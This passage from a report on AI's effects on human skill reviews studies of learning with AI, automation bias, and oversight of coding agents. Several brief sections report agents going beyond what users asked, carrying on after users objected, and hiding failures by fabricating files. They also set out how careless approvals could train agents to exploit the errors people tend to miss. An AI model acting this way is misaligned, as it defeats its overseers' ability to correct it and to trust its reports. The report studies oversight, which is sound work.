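During practice, the chatbot group scored 48% higher than the control group, and the tutor group scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the control group, and the tutor group scored about the same.

Bastani and colleagues think the chatbot group used the AI as a "crutch". The tutor seems to have prevented most of the harm, but pupils who more than doubled their practice scores with it were not measurably better at maths afterwards. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, more cautiously treats the tutor result as suggesting, but not proving, that good design can prevent harm. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the tutor's hints from that of the teachers' input, since the plain chatbot had neither.

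The pupils misjudged how much they had learned. Those with the chatbot felt they had learned as much as their peers, and those with the tutor thought they had done significantly better, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. This supports Macnamara and colleagues' suggestion that trainees may mistake their assisted performance for their own ability.

### Giving up sooner

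*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three shorter experiments with 1,222 people online. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant that already had the solutions, so they could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone.

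People with the assistant solved more of the practice problems. On the last three problems, however, they solved 57% on average and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. Nobody lost money for a wrong answer, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up rather than of inability.

Part of this gap probably came from how the researchers chose whose results to count. They left out anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the practice problems. This rule removed people who could not do fractions from the control group, but such people could stay in the AI group by copying the AI's answers. It removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group.

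The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. It also gave the control group a panel of solutions they had already seen, which disappeared when the assistant did. The AI group then solved 71% of problems and the control group 77%, a smaller gap than before but still statistically significant. The AI group skipped 10% and the control group 7%, a difference that was not significant. The differences were larger in a third experiment, on reading comprehension, where the AI group solved 76% and skipped 8%, while the control group solved 89% and skipped 1%. The evidence that people solve fewer problems after using AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that they give up more often.

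Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder. But participants may also have been annoyed at losing the assistant, and they had no financial reason to keep trying. The researchers tested them immediately and say they don't know whether the effect would have lasted even a few hours.

### Learning a new tool at work

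Mr Jones is more like the participants in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). The researchers asked 52 programmers, most of them experienced, to learn Trio, ready-made code for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

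The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The AI group therefore scored 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter lower in relative terms. Reports often give this result as "17%", which can make it look the same as the result for the Turkish pupils.

The AI group didn't gain much in return. They finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The time saved was small partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. However, all of them completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

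The largest gap was in debugging, which means finding and explaining faults in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. The typical person in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. People who oversee AI-written code need to be able to debug it, and debugging was the skill the AI group practised least.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 55 programming students. Those who worked without AI did better on a quiz about the work, immediately and 48 hours later. At the later test, 41% of the students who had used AI could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others. However, recalling code is different from being able to program, and people naturally remember less of what they did not write.

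### When AI helps people learn

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that AI improved learning. The study gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. About half were allowed to use AI, and roughly two-thirds of those did. All the students then took a test without AI.

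Students without AI answered 56% of the questions correctly, and those with access scored about seven percentage points higher. The gain was 0.28 standard deviations (0.27 in Contractor and Reyes's July 2026 version), which would move an average student ahead of about 61% of the control group if scores follow a bell curve. A week later, the students with access were still ahead by 0.21 standard deviations, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

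The immediate gain may be overestimated, because students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during the first test. When the researchers excluded everyone who admitted to this, the gain fell to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the later result avoids this problem. In that session, students also wrote an essay without AI, and graders rated the AI group's essays somewhat higher. This finding is less certain, because the July version reported little change in essay quality.

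Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other experiments and also found a positive result. On average, people who had learned with AI scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on tests taken without it. But many experiments in this field use specially designed tutors, so the average is a poor guide to how much people learn with an ordinary chatbot.

Evidence from work is also encouraging. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues of 5,172 customer service workers. With an AI system suggesting replies during chats, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and newer and less skilled workers gained most. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) notes that during system outages, workers who had used the AI still handled chats faster than before they had it. They may have picked up good habits from the suggestions.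 But the study covered one kind of work at one company, and the outages were not a planned test of what workers had learned.

Autor and colleagues ran a three-month trial, much longer than most experiments, in which they gave an AI drafting tool to some of 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. According to the newsletter The Signal, the tool improved the quality of their work by 0.38 standard deviations at 90 days, and juniors gained most. In a final task without AI, the lawyers who had used the tool still did better than the control group, by 0.32 standard deviations. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, specifies that two independent raters would score each task.

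Without the tool, senior lawyers kept a clear advantage, but juniors showed no average gain. Yao explains that, compared with the control group, more juniors did well and more did badly. Autor and colleagues suggest that AI sped up learning for some and replaced it for others. If so, the bank could learn little from Mr Jones's results with the system about which group he belonged to.

Law students at the University of Minnesota also seem to have benefited from using AI. In an experiment with about 100 students, one group used AI from the outset and the other used it only for a final edit, according to Midwest Frontier AI. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, says in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that those who used it early did better later, even without it. Both groups had AI at some point, so the experiment is mainly evidence about when to use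 it. Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026) adds that the tasks were more structured than much real legal work.

| Experiment | With AI | Afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues: chatbot | Practice scores 48% higher | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues: tutor | Practice scores 127% higher | About the same |
| Liu and colleagues: second experiment | More problems solved | 71% solved, against 77% |
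| Shen and Tamkin | No significant gain in speed | 50% on the quiz, against 67% |
| Contractor and Reyes | Essays rated 0.34 standard deviations higher | Test scores 0.28 standard deviations higher, then 0.21 after a week |
| Autor and colleagues | Work 0.38 standard deviations better at 90 days | 0.32 standard deviations better overall, but no average gain for juniors |

### Answers or explanations?

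One possible reason for the conflicting results is that people wanted different things from the AI. Mr Jones could ask the system whether to approve a seasonal worker's loan, and so skip the thinking he needs to practise. Or he could ask why irregular income makes a loan riskier and then decide for himself, in which case the answer may help him do that thinking.

The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly steer people towards different ways of using the same tool. Contractor and Reyes identified six, including the Turkish experiment. In four of them, people steered away from simply taking answers did better afterwards, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. The methods included a fixed sequence of prompts and a requirement to take notes. In one of the other two, written advice persuaded students to paste fewer questions into the AI but did not raise their exam scores. In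 the other, a specially designed tutor taught people no more than ChatGPT did.

AI can also leave the whole task to the learner and comment on the result. Fan describes an experiment in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI system assessed and guided them. They improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) varied the point penalty for AI help rather than its content. They had 124 people solve logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order. Each solved puzzle earned one point, and some people could give up a small fraction of a point to have the AI reveal where one object belonged. People with the lower penalty asked for help about twice as often, although the statistical support for this difference was weak. Afterwards, without AI, all the groups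 were equally accurate but differed in speed. People who had had the lower penalty took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had AI help and 87 for those who had had the higher penalty.

### Why people's own choices can mislead

In other studies, people used AI however they liked, and researchers then compared the results. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of people with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. This doesn't establish that asking for hints protected them, because people chose how to use the assistant.

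But another group in the same experiment shows why this is risky. People who had the assistant but said they never used it solved 89% of the final problems, against 77% in the control group. Both groups practised without AI, so the practice is unlikely to explain the gap. More likely, people who were good at fractions or enjoyed them saw no need for help. The groups scored about the same on the test at the start, but it had only three easy problems and could easily have missed such differences. People who asked for hints may likewise have been keener or more able than people who asked for answers.

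Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers and sorted those with AI into six patterns of use. People who asked conceptual questions, or asked for explanations along with the code, averaged between 65% and 86% on the quiz. Those who left the coding or debugging to the AI averaged between 24% and 39%. The difference is large, but it should be interpreted cautiously because each pattern describes only two to seven people, who chose how to use the AI themselves.

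Contractor and Reyes likewise found that students who had AI write for them lost their advantage within a week. Their essays were 1.5 standard deviations better than the control group's while they had AI, and slightly worse without it. Only about six students, or 9% of those who used AI, had it write for them. Wu and colleagues found that people who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more, but again people chose how long to try.

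Even randomized experiments don't fully settle how people should use AI because, as Fan points out, researchers can assign a tool but not the thinking that people do with it. One pupil may read a hint without effort, while another may check a finished answer line by line. The experiments therefore support giving people tools that make them do more of the work, but they don't prove that every learner who asks for explanations will learn more.

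### Motive, time and delay

The people in these experiments also had different reasons to learn. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn the topic and that they would have to show they understood it. Each correct answer earned a ticket in a lottery for $100 prizes. Students gained little by finishing early because they had to stay for most of the hour. Both groups spent about the same time studying, but the students with AI used it to spend less of that time writing and more reading and searching, and they enjoyed the work more.

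Shen and Tamkin, by contrast, paid everyone a flat fee and told them to work as fast as they could. Mr Jones's situation would be closer to this if the bank judged him on how many applications he cleared. Contractor and Reyes warn that students outside the laboratory may use AI to save time, and could then learn less overall. They cite research by Strömberg and colleagues on Chinese secondary pupils, in which the losses were concentrated among AI users who finished their homework fastest. Those who took as long as pupils without AI scored just as well in exams.

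The kind of learning may matter too. Someone can learn what gene editing is from a clear explanation, but learning to add fractions or fix code takes practice. This might explain why AI helped the undergraduates but not the Turkish pupils or the programmers, though none of these experiments compared the two kinds of learning directly.

The results also depend on how long after practice people are tested. Fan cites research showing that practice that feels harder often produces longer-lasting learning, so an immediate test can make easy practice look better than it is. It can also make AI look worse if losing it briefly unsettles people. The longest delay in these experiments was 45 days, in one by Barcaui that Fan summarises. On a surprise test, people who had studied with unrestricted access to a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.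 So the harm can outlast the first few minutes, and some of the undergraduates' gains also appear to have lasted a week.

### From an hour to a career

Short experiments show that AI can take away useful practice, but they can't show how much skill a trainee would lack after five years. The losses might add up, since someone who never learned the basics will struggle with anything that builds on them. But people might instead learn to use AI better, or catch up once they need the skill. A programmer who learned little about Trio in 35 minutes could read the documentation the next morning, but Mr Jones would find it much harder to make up for several years of never assessing a loan himself.

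The studies that follow people for years don't assign AI at random. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so the study relied on signs such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, most users with stronger signs of AI use improved a little more slowly. A difference of one standard deviation in these signs was associated with gaining about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain.

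This pattern did not clearly hold for programmers who had reached elite contests that ban AI. Among recent entrants to one such contest, those whose practice had shifted more towards signs of AI use were on teams that scored somewhat higher, though the link was only borderline significant. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds filter out people who use AI to replace practice rather than support it.

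That is plausible, but solving a problem at the first attempt is also a sign of a good programmer. The timing of the change in how people practised did not closely match the release of AI tools. Codeforces does not enforce any ban on AI in its own contests, so its ratings may partly measure how well people use AI.

Another long-term study found much larger losses among Chinese school pupils. PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* reports that scores in county-wide exams fell by about 23% among pupils who took up AI. Their scores in the national entrance exams fell by an estimated 7%, although most of the pupils who used AI had started only recently. The researchers allowed for earlier scores and family background, but pupils who start using AI may differ in ways that are harder to measure, such as losing interest in school.

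The tools have also changed since these studies. The Turkish pupils used GPT-4, and the programmers and undergraduates used GPT-4o, all by typing questions into a chat. Newer AI agents can carry out a whole programming task from one instruction. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when using agents, because composing a question at least makes them think about the problem, but they did not test this. An agent could also explain its work to a trainee who asked, though the trainee could finish the job without asking anything.

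## Can people who rely on AI still catch its mistakes?

Ms Irving's bank counts on her to reject the system's bad recommendations, and Mr Jones will eventually have to do the same. This differs from assessing a loan alone because she has to suspect that a plausible answer is wrong, then stick to her own view. Researchers study this by giving people advice that contains mistakes, often planted, and recording what they decide.

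### Physicians and wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians received sound recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

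Physicians given sound AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice in three of their six cases scored 73.3%. Their top diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. The gap between the groups understates the effect of flawed advice, because the second group's averages include three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the second group's top diagnosis was right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice.

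The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than none. Part of the gap may exist because the other physicians benefited from good advice. An older experiment, reported by Candelon and colleagues (2023) in *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI*, did include a group without AI. Consultants had to identify the cause of a company's problems from its figures and interviews with its executives, and those who used GPT-4 did 23% worse than those who worked without it. The researchers had chosen a task that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong, and newer models might get it right, but the result shows that bad advice can be worse than none.

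Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The researchers recorded each physician's own answer before showing them an AI system's answer and its sources. The physicians could then change their answers. The AI's mistakes were its own, not planted.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 cases a physician started with the right answer and the system gave a wrong one, and in 17 of those the physician gave up the right answer. Physicians kept the right answer in only 8 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the system's answer, compared with 23 of the 25 where they thought none did. The numbers are small, and physicians who already found the system's answer convincing may have read the sources more generously.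 Still, it is easy to see how a source that seems to support a wrong answer could mislead a conscientious reader.

Error rates from such studies are easy to misread because they can be shares of different things. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, and dropped a right judgement for wrong AI advice in about 7% of all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right. Chanda's physicians gave up a right answer in 35% of the cases where they were right at first and the AI was wrong, which is about 2% of all 736 decisions. The 2% is a better guide to how often patients might suffer, and the 35% to how well the physicians work as a safeguard.

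### Does experience protect people?

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
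|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the AI's suggestions were right, but a large difference when they were wrong. This is good evidence that competence matters for catching errors, and a reason to worry about losing it. But competence is not enough by itself, since even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than not when the suggestions were wrong. The AI was simulated, and a hospital would probably notice if a real system was wrong in 12 out of 40 cases. Rarer errors would do less damage, but might be harder to stay alert for.

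### Errors that outlast the system

People can also keep making an AI system's mistakes after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to classify images of imaginary tissue as diseased or healthy, depending on whether most cells were dark or light. Some participants saw a simulated AI's label for each image. The AI labelled 50 of the 60 images correctly, but mislabelled every image with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

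In an experiment with 199 people, those who used the AI misclassified 35% of these images, compared with 6% for those without it. When everyone then classified similar images without the AI, the people who had used it still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% for the others.

In another of their experiments, half of the participants started without AI. They misclassified 7% of the difficult images at first, and 37% once the AI began advising them. A lack of skill cannot explain the rise, because they had shown a few minutes earlier that they could do the task. About 81% of all participants in the experiment said they had noticed the AI making mistakes, so at least some of this half knew it could be wrong.

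The participants were not clinicians, and their mistakes harmed nobody. The test without AI also came straight after the practice with it, so it is unclear how long the habit would last. A follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), found that people copied fewer of the system's mistakes if they had read that it was wrong 20% of the time rather than right 80% of the time. A general warning also helped, but people with AI still made more errors than people who had never had it.

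### Is lost skill to blame?

The three physicians let the bad acne prescription through for different reasons. Dr Adams lacked skill, Dr Brown wasn't paying enough attention, and Dr Clark lacked time or authority. Similar failures of all three kinds occurred in the experiments.

Less experienced radiologists resisted fewer wrong suggestions, which suggests that some people resemble Dr Adams. The people sorting tissue images were more like Dr Brown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people had to check suggestions for labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Many of them were probably like Dr Brown too. This is a failure of incentives or patience, since having to work harder to disagree doesn't make people less skilled.

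A second trial with planted errors supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, which gave bad advice in three. Those who also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light rating its answer to each case scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The cues taught no medicine, so at least some physicians may have had knowledge they were not using. But the ratings came from three other AI models, and a physician without that knowledge could also have scored higher by distrusting answers rated red.

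In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not much change how often experts gave up a correct judgement, but it made their estimates less accurate.

None of these experiments tested people before and after years of relying on AI, so they can't show that reliance made anyone worse at catching errors. But they do show that people miss errors they have the skill to catch, so a hospital that protected its doctors' skills would solve only part of the problem.

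### Watching an AI agent work

The operator of an AI agent has to judge both its actions and its final output. Most of the research is on agents that write software.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed a visible check, and sometimes it contained a defect that the checks did not detect. People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

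Surveys that ask people how carefully they think call for caution. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, and those who were more confident in generative AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. Such a survey can show how people believe they work, so it can't establish whether they missed more errors. Thinking less about an answer that is nearly always right may also be sensible.

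Surveys are more useful for finding out which checks people admit to skipping. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code. Agents also prompt developers to approve actions such as deleting data or opening files containing passwords, and 64% of the developers often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code.

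Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

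One explanation is approval fatigue, in which people get so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. Some avoid the requests altogether by turning on automatic approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports it studied. Users had accepted the risk because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, including some of the same ones, the prompt was uninformative. It might show a routine-looking command to run a script without showing what the script would do, so even an alert expert could approve it by mistake.

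However, not every approval is a lapse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these oversteps, but 30 of them let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Many probably thought the call was a good idea. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn of the opposite mistake of treating repeated approvals as a sign of what people want when they may be tired or short of time.

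Sometimes the operator has no real chance to step in. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes incidents in which agents finished consequential actions faster than anyone could react. Where agents had less autonomy and intervention still failed, the most common reason was that the agent carried on after the user objected (25 of 42 incidents). More skill would not have helped these users, who were in the same position as Dr Clark.

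### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems make one another worse. In an August 2026 position paper, they claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising AI agents weakens the abilities needed to supervise them. They review other people's research and present no new data.

The argument is that agents produce plans, explanations and actions faster than people can review them, and keep asking for approval, so people begin to approve without checking. The surveys and incident reports support this, but mostly with users' own accounts of their behavior.

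The evidence that people lose the skill to judge work when they approve it instead of doing it is indirect. It comes from older automation, from studies of chatbots and from tasks such as colonoscopy, where the results conflict. To test the claim, researchers would have to spend months tracking how many planted errors people catch while supervising AI agents. The loss is also partly due to not doing the work, rather than to overseeing it, and it depends on how closely people review, as with Ms Irving's loans.

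The final step concerns training. Developers often use people's reactions to train and evaluate AI systems. If they treat a tired user's quick approval as success, agents could learn to write confident, simplified summaries that are easy to skim. Users would then look even less closely. An agent might also learn which failures people tend to miss. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures, for example by fabricating files, but that is not evidence that careless approvals taught them to. They rightly call the loop "potential", because nobody has shown all of it happening.

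### Will the problem solve itself?

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise during a long plan. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced users of the coding agent Claude Code approved actions automatically more often, but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have learned to watch for trouble instead of checking every step, but interrupting more often doesn't show that they interrupt at the right moments.

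Mitchell and colleagues also point to people's own reports of mental decline and to reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI. Both are weak evidence about whether someone can supervise an agent.

Another objection is that better tools will be enough. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but reply that explanations can increase misplaced trust and that no interface will eliminate the fatigue of a long session. The dermatology results support the first point, since more physicians accepted a wrong answer when sources seemed to support it. But Dissanayake's participants caught errors well when a check failed visibly. Tools that expose mistakes are therefore more promising than tools that provide reasons to accept an answer, although they can expose only the mistakes they detect.

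The last objection is that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, that current rules still require oversight, and that training on human preferences will not produce trustworthy agents if the humans are too tired to judge them. The first two replies are convincing for now. The third is weaker, because they also say that developers are moving towards training on feedback from AI. If so, careless human approvals will do less damage to training, but people will also have less chance to correct the system.

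### When a rule gives false assurance

If people often miss errors, a law that requires them to check may not make a system safe. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that most evidence shows people cannot reliably provide the protection these policies are meant to ensure. In London, for instance, police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

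Green also argues that requiring human review can itself do harm, because it makes a flawed system look acceptable and lets an agency adopt it with less scrutiny. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, a program that assesses the risk defendants pose, but still allowed judges to use it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. Green replies that a court that doesn't trust a tool should demand a better one or stop using it. Discretion is a poor remedy, because judges often depart from such tools in harsher and racially biased ways. The official who made the final decision may then take the blame for a system that others chose, as in Elish's moral crumple zones.

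Green's evidence predates modern chatbots, but the dermatology study offers some support. Its counts imply that the AI system alone was right in 87.5% of cases, whereas physicians who had the final say were right in 82.6%. The physicians did better with the system's help than without it, but they failed to adopt correct advice 61 times when their own answer was wrong, and rejected wrong advice 31 times when their own answer was right.

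However, these were exam-style questions, and a physician with a real patient may know things that the system doesn't. Green also mentions child welfare staff in Pennsylvania's Allegheny County who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. So it would be too strong to say that people can't oversee AI. Green more defensibly demands that agencies show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system. Dr Davis's hospital could do this by measuring how often its doctors reject wrong diagnoses and how often they reject right ones. Given the results, it might stop relying on her signature.

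## When is it acceptable to let a skill go?

Many people lost the skill of mental arithmetic because they used pocket calculators, and few miss it. Buijsman and colleagues think this loss rarely matters, provided that people first did enough arithmetic to get a feel for numbers. Someone with that feel will notice that dinner for four can't have cost £4,000, even if they can no longer add up the bill in their head.

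Calculators don't seem to have held pupils back either. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which pupils who used calculators got better at calculating and solving problems. If AI systems are like calculators in this respect, Dr Davis's hospital could stop worrying about what she can do without them.

Buijsman and colleagues doubt that AI systems are comparable to calculators. Calculators are far more reliable, and their serious failures are easier to spot. Nobody has to practise sums by hand before doing high-risk calculations, but Buijsman and colleagues think people who share a high-risk task with AI need to practise it without AI. Margondai and colleagues suggest that AI might also differ because a calculator leaves its user to work out which sum to do, while generative AI can take over all the thinking.

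Still, losing a skill can serve a larger purpose. Buijsman and colleagues argue that the programmer's lost ability to code unaided may be harmless if the programmer now produces better code with AI than they ever did alone. They worry more about losing the ability to make decisions. But it is hard to separate coding from making decisions, because programmers have to decide things such as how to store customers' passwords. Ms Irving could also say that her larger purpose is for the bank to lend money wisely, by whatever method.

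### Do these reasons weaken as AI improves?

AI models are quickly catching up with people in reliability on some tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted the same coding and optimisation tasks. A programmer's unaided skill is therefore worth less than it was, at least as a way of getting good code.

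Models do less well on tasks where no computer can check the answer. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are catching up on such tasks. METR rates newer models as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

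Results on test tasks may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares forecasts based on benchmark scores with OpenAI's data on work inside the company, and calculates that the forecasts overstate by a factor of 33 the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. A hospital would do better to measure how well a system performs on the hospital's own patients.

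A more accurate system makes fewer errors, but the remaining ones aren't necessarily easier to spot, and they may be harder to spot if its developers fixed the obvious ones first. But spotting errors matters less once they are so rare that missing all of them would do little harm.

### The case for letting go

If a system decides better than the person checking it, the checks may add more errors than they remove. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, mostly on systems that predate generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23.

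People and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone.

In one research team's experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but people working with the AI reached only 69%. When the task was identifying birds, people scored 81% and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves over the AI.

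Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers and again found that people did better with AI than without it. In the 171 comparisons that included the AI working alone, people working with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. AI agents did most of the reviewing, from finding papers to extracting numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work. A medical trial by Goh and colleagues fits the pattern. Margondai and colleagues report that physicians working with GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

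Driving may be the clearest case for letting a skill go. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, cites insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Krook presents this as an objection to his own view. If driving yourself makes a journey more dangerous, there seems to be little reason for everyone to stay good at it.

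These results are a strong argument against having a person review every decision, but a weaker one for letting the skill disappear, because skill made people useful in the bird experiment. A birdwatcher who relied on the AI for ten years might end up no more help than the people judging hotel reviews. If Dr Davis's skill declined in the same way, the hospital could cite her poor record at catching errors as proof that it never needed her judgement, even though its own system had caused the decline. Most of these experiments also tested people over a short period with the AI always available, so they can't show what happens when it isn't.

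### What happens when the system is down?

Ms King manages a hospital pharmacy where an AI system sets drug doses and pharmacists check them. At first, the system gets 1% of doses wrong and the pharmacists catch 80% of its errors. When the system is down, they set the doses themselves and get 5% wrong. Some years later, the hospital has a better system that gets only 0.1% wrong. But the pharmacists are out of practice, so they catch only 30% of its errors and get 15% wrong when they work alone.

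Suppose each system is down for 1% of cases, so that out of every 1,000 doses it handles 990 and the pharmacists handle ten. The old system gets about ten of its 990 doses wrong, and the pharmacists miss two of those errors. They also make an average of 0.5 errors in their own ten doses, so about 2.5 errors go uncaught in total. The new system gets about one dose wrong, and the pharmacists miss that error 70% of the time. They also make an average of 1.5 errors in their own ten doses, so about 2.2 errors go uncaught in total.

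| Share of cases with the system down | Old system, practised pharmacists | New system, out-of-practice pharmacists | New system, practised pharmacists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 errors per 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 2% | 3.0 | 3.7 | 1.2 |

At 1%, patients are slightly safer than before, despite the lost skill. They are as safe as before at about 1.3% and worse off at 2%, even though the new system makes a tenth as many errors as the old one.

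The last column of the table is a fairer comparison for Ms King, because she could have bought the better system and kept her staff in practice. At 1% downtime, doing both would have cut errors to 0.7 per 1,000 doses instead of 2.2. Most of the difference comes from the ten doses that the pharmacists set alone. Whether the reduction justifies the practice depends on how much harm a wrong dose does.

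The example so far assumes that pharmacists never overrule a correct dose. Suppose they overrule one correct dose in every 1,000. With the old system, their checks still prevent about eight errors and add one. With the new system, even practised pharmacists would prevent only about 0.8 and add one, so Ms King should stop the routine checks. But she would still need people who can set doses during an outage. She could therefore accept the argument that human correction adds errors and still keep the skill, though the pharmacists would have to practise it in some other way.

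The sums also depend on outages being random. A cyberattack or a flood could take the system down when the hospital is busiest, and out-of-practice pharmacists might then get more than 15% wrong.

### Unfamiliar cases and the need for reasons

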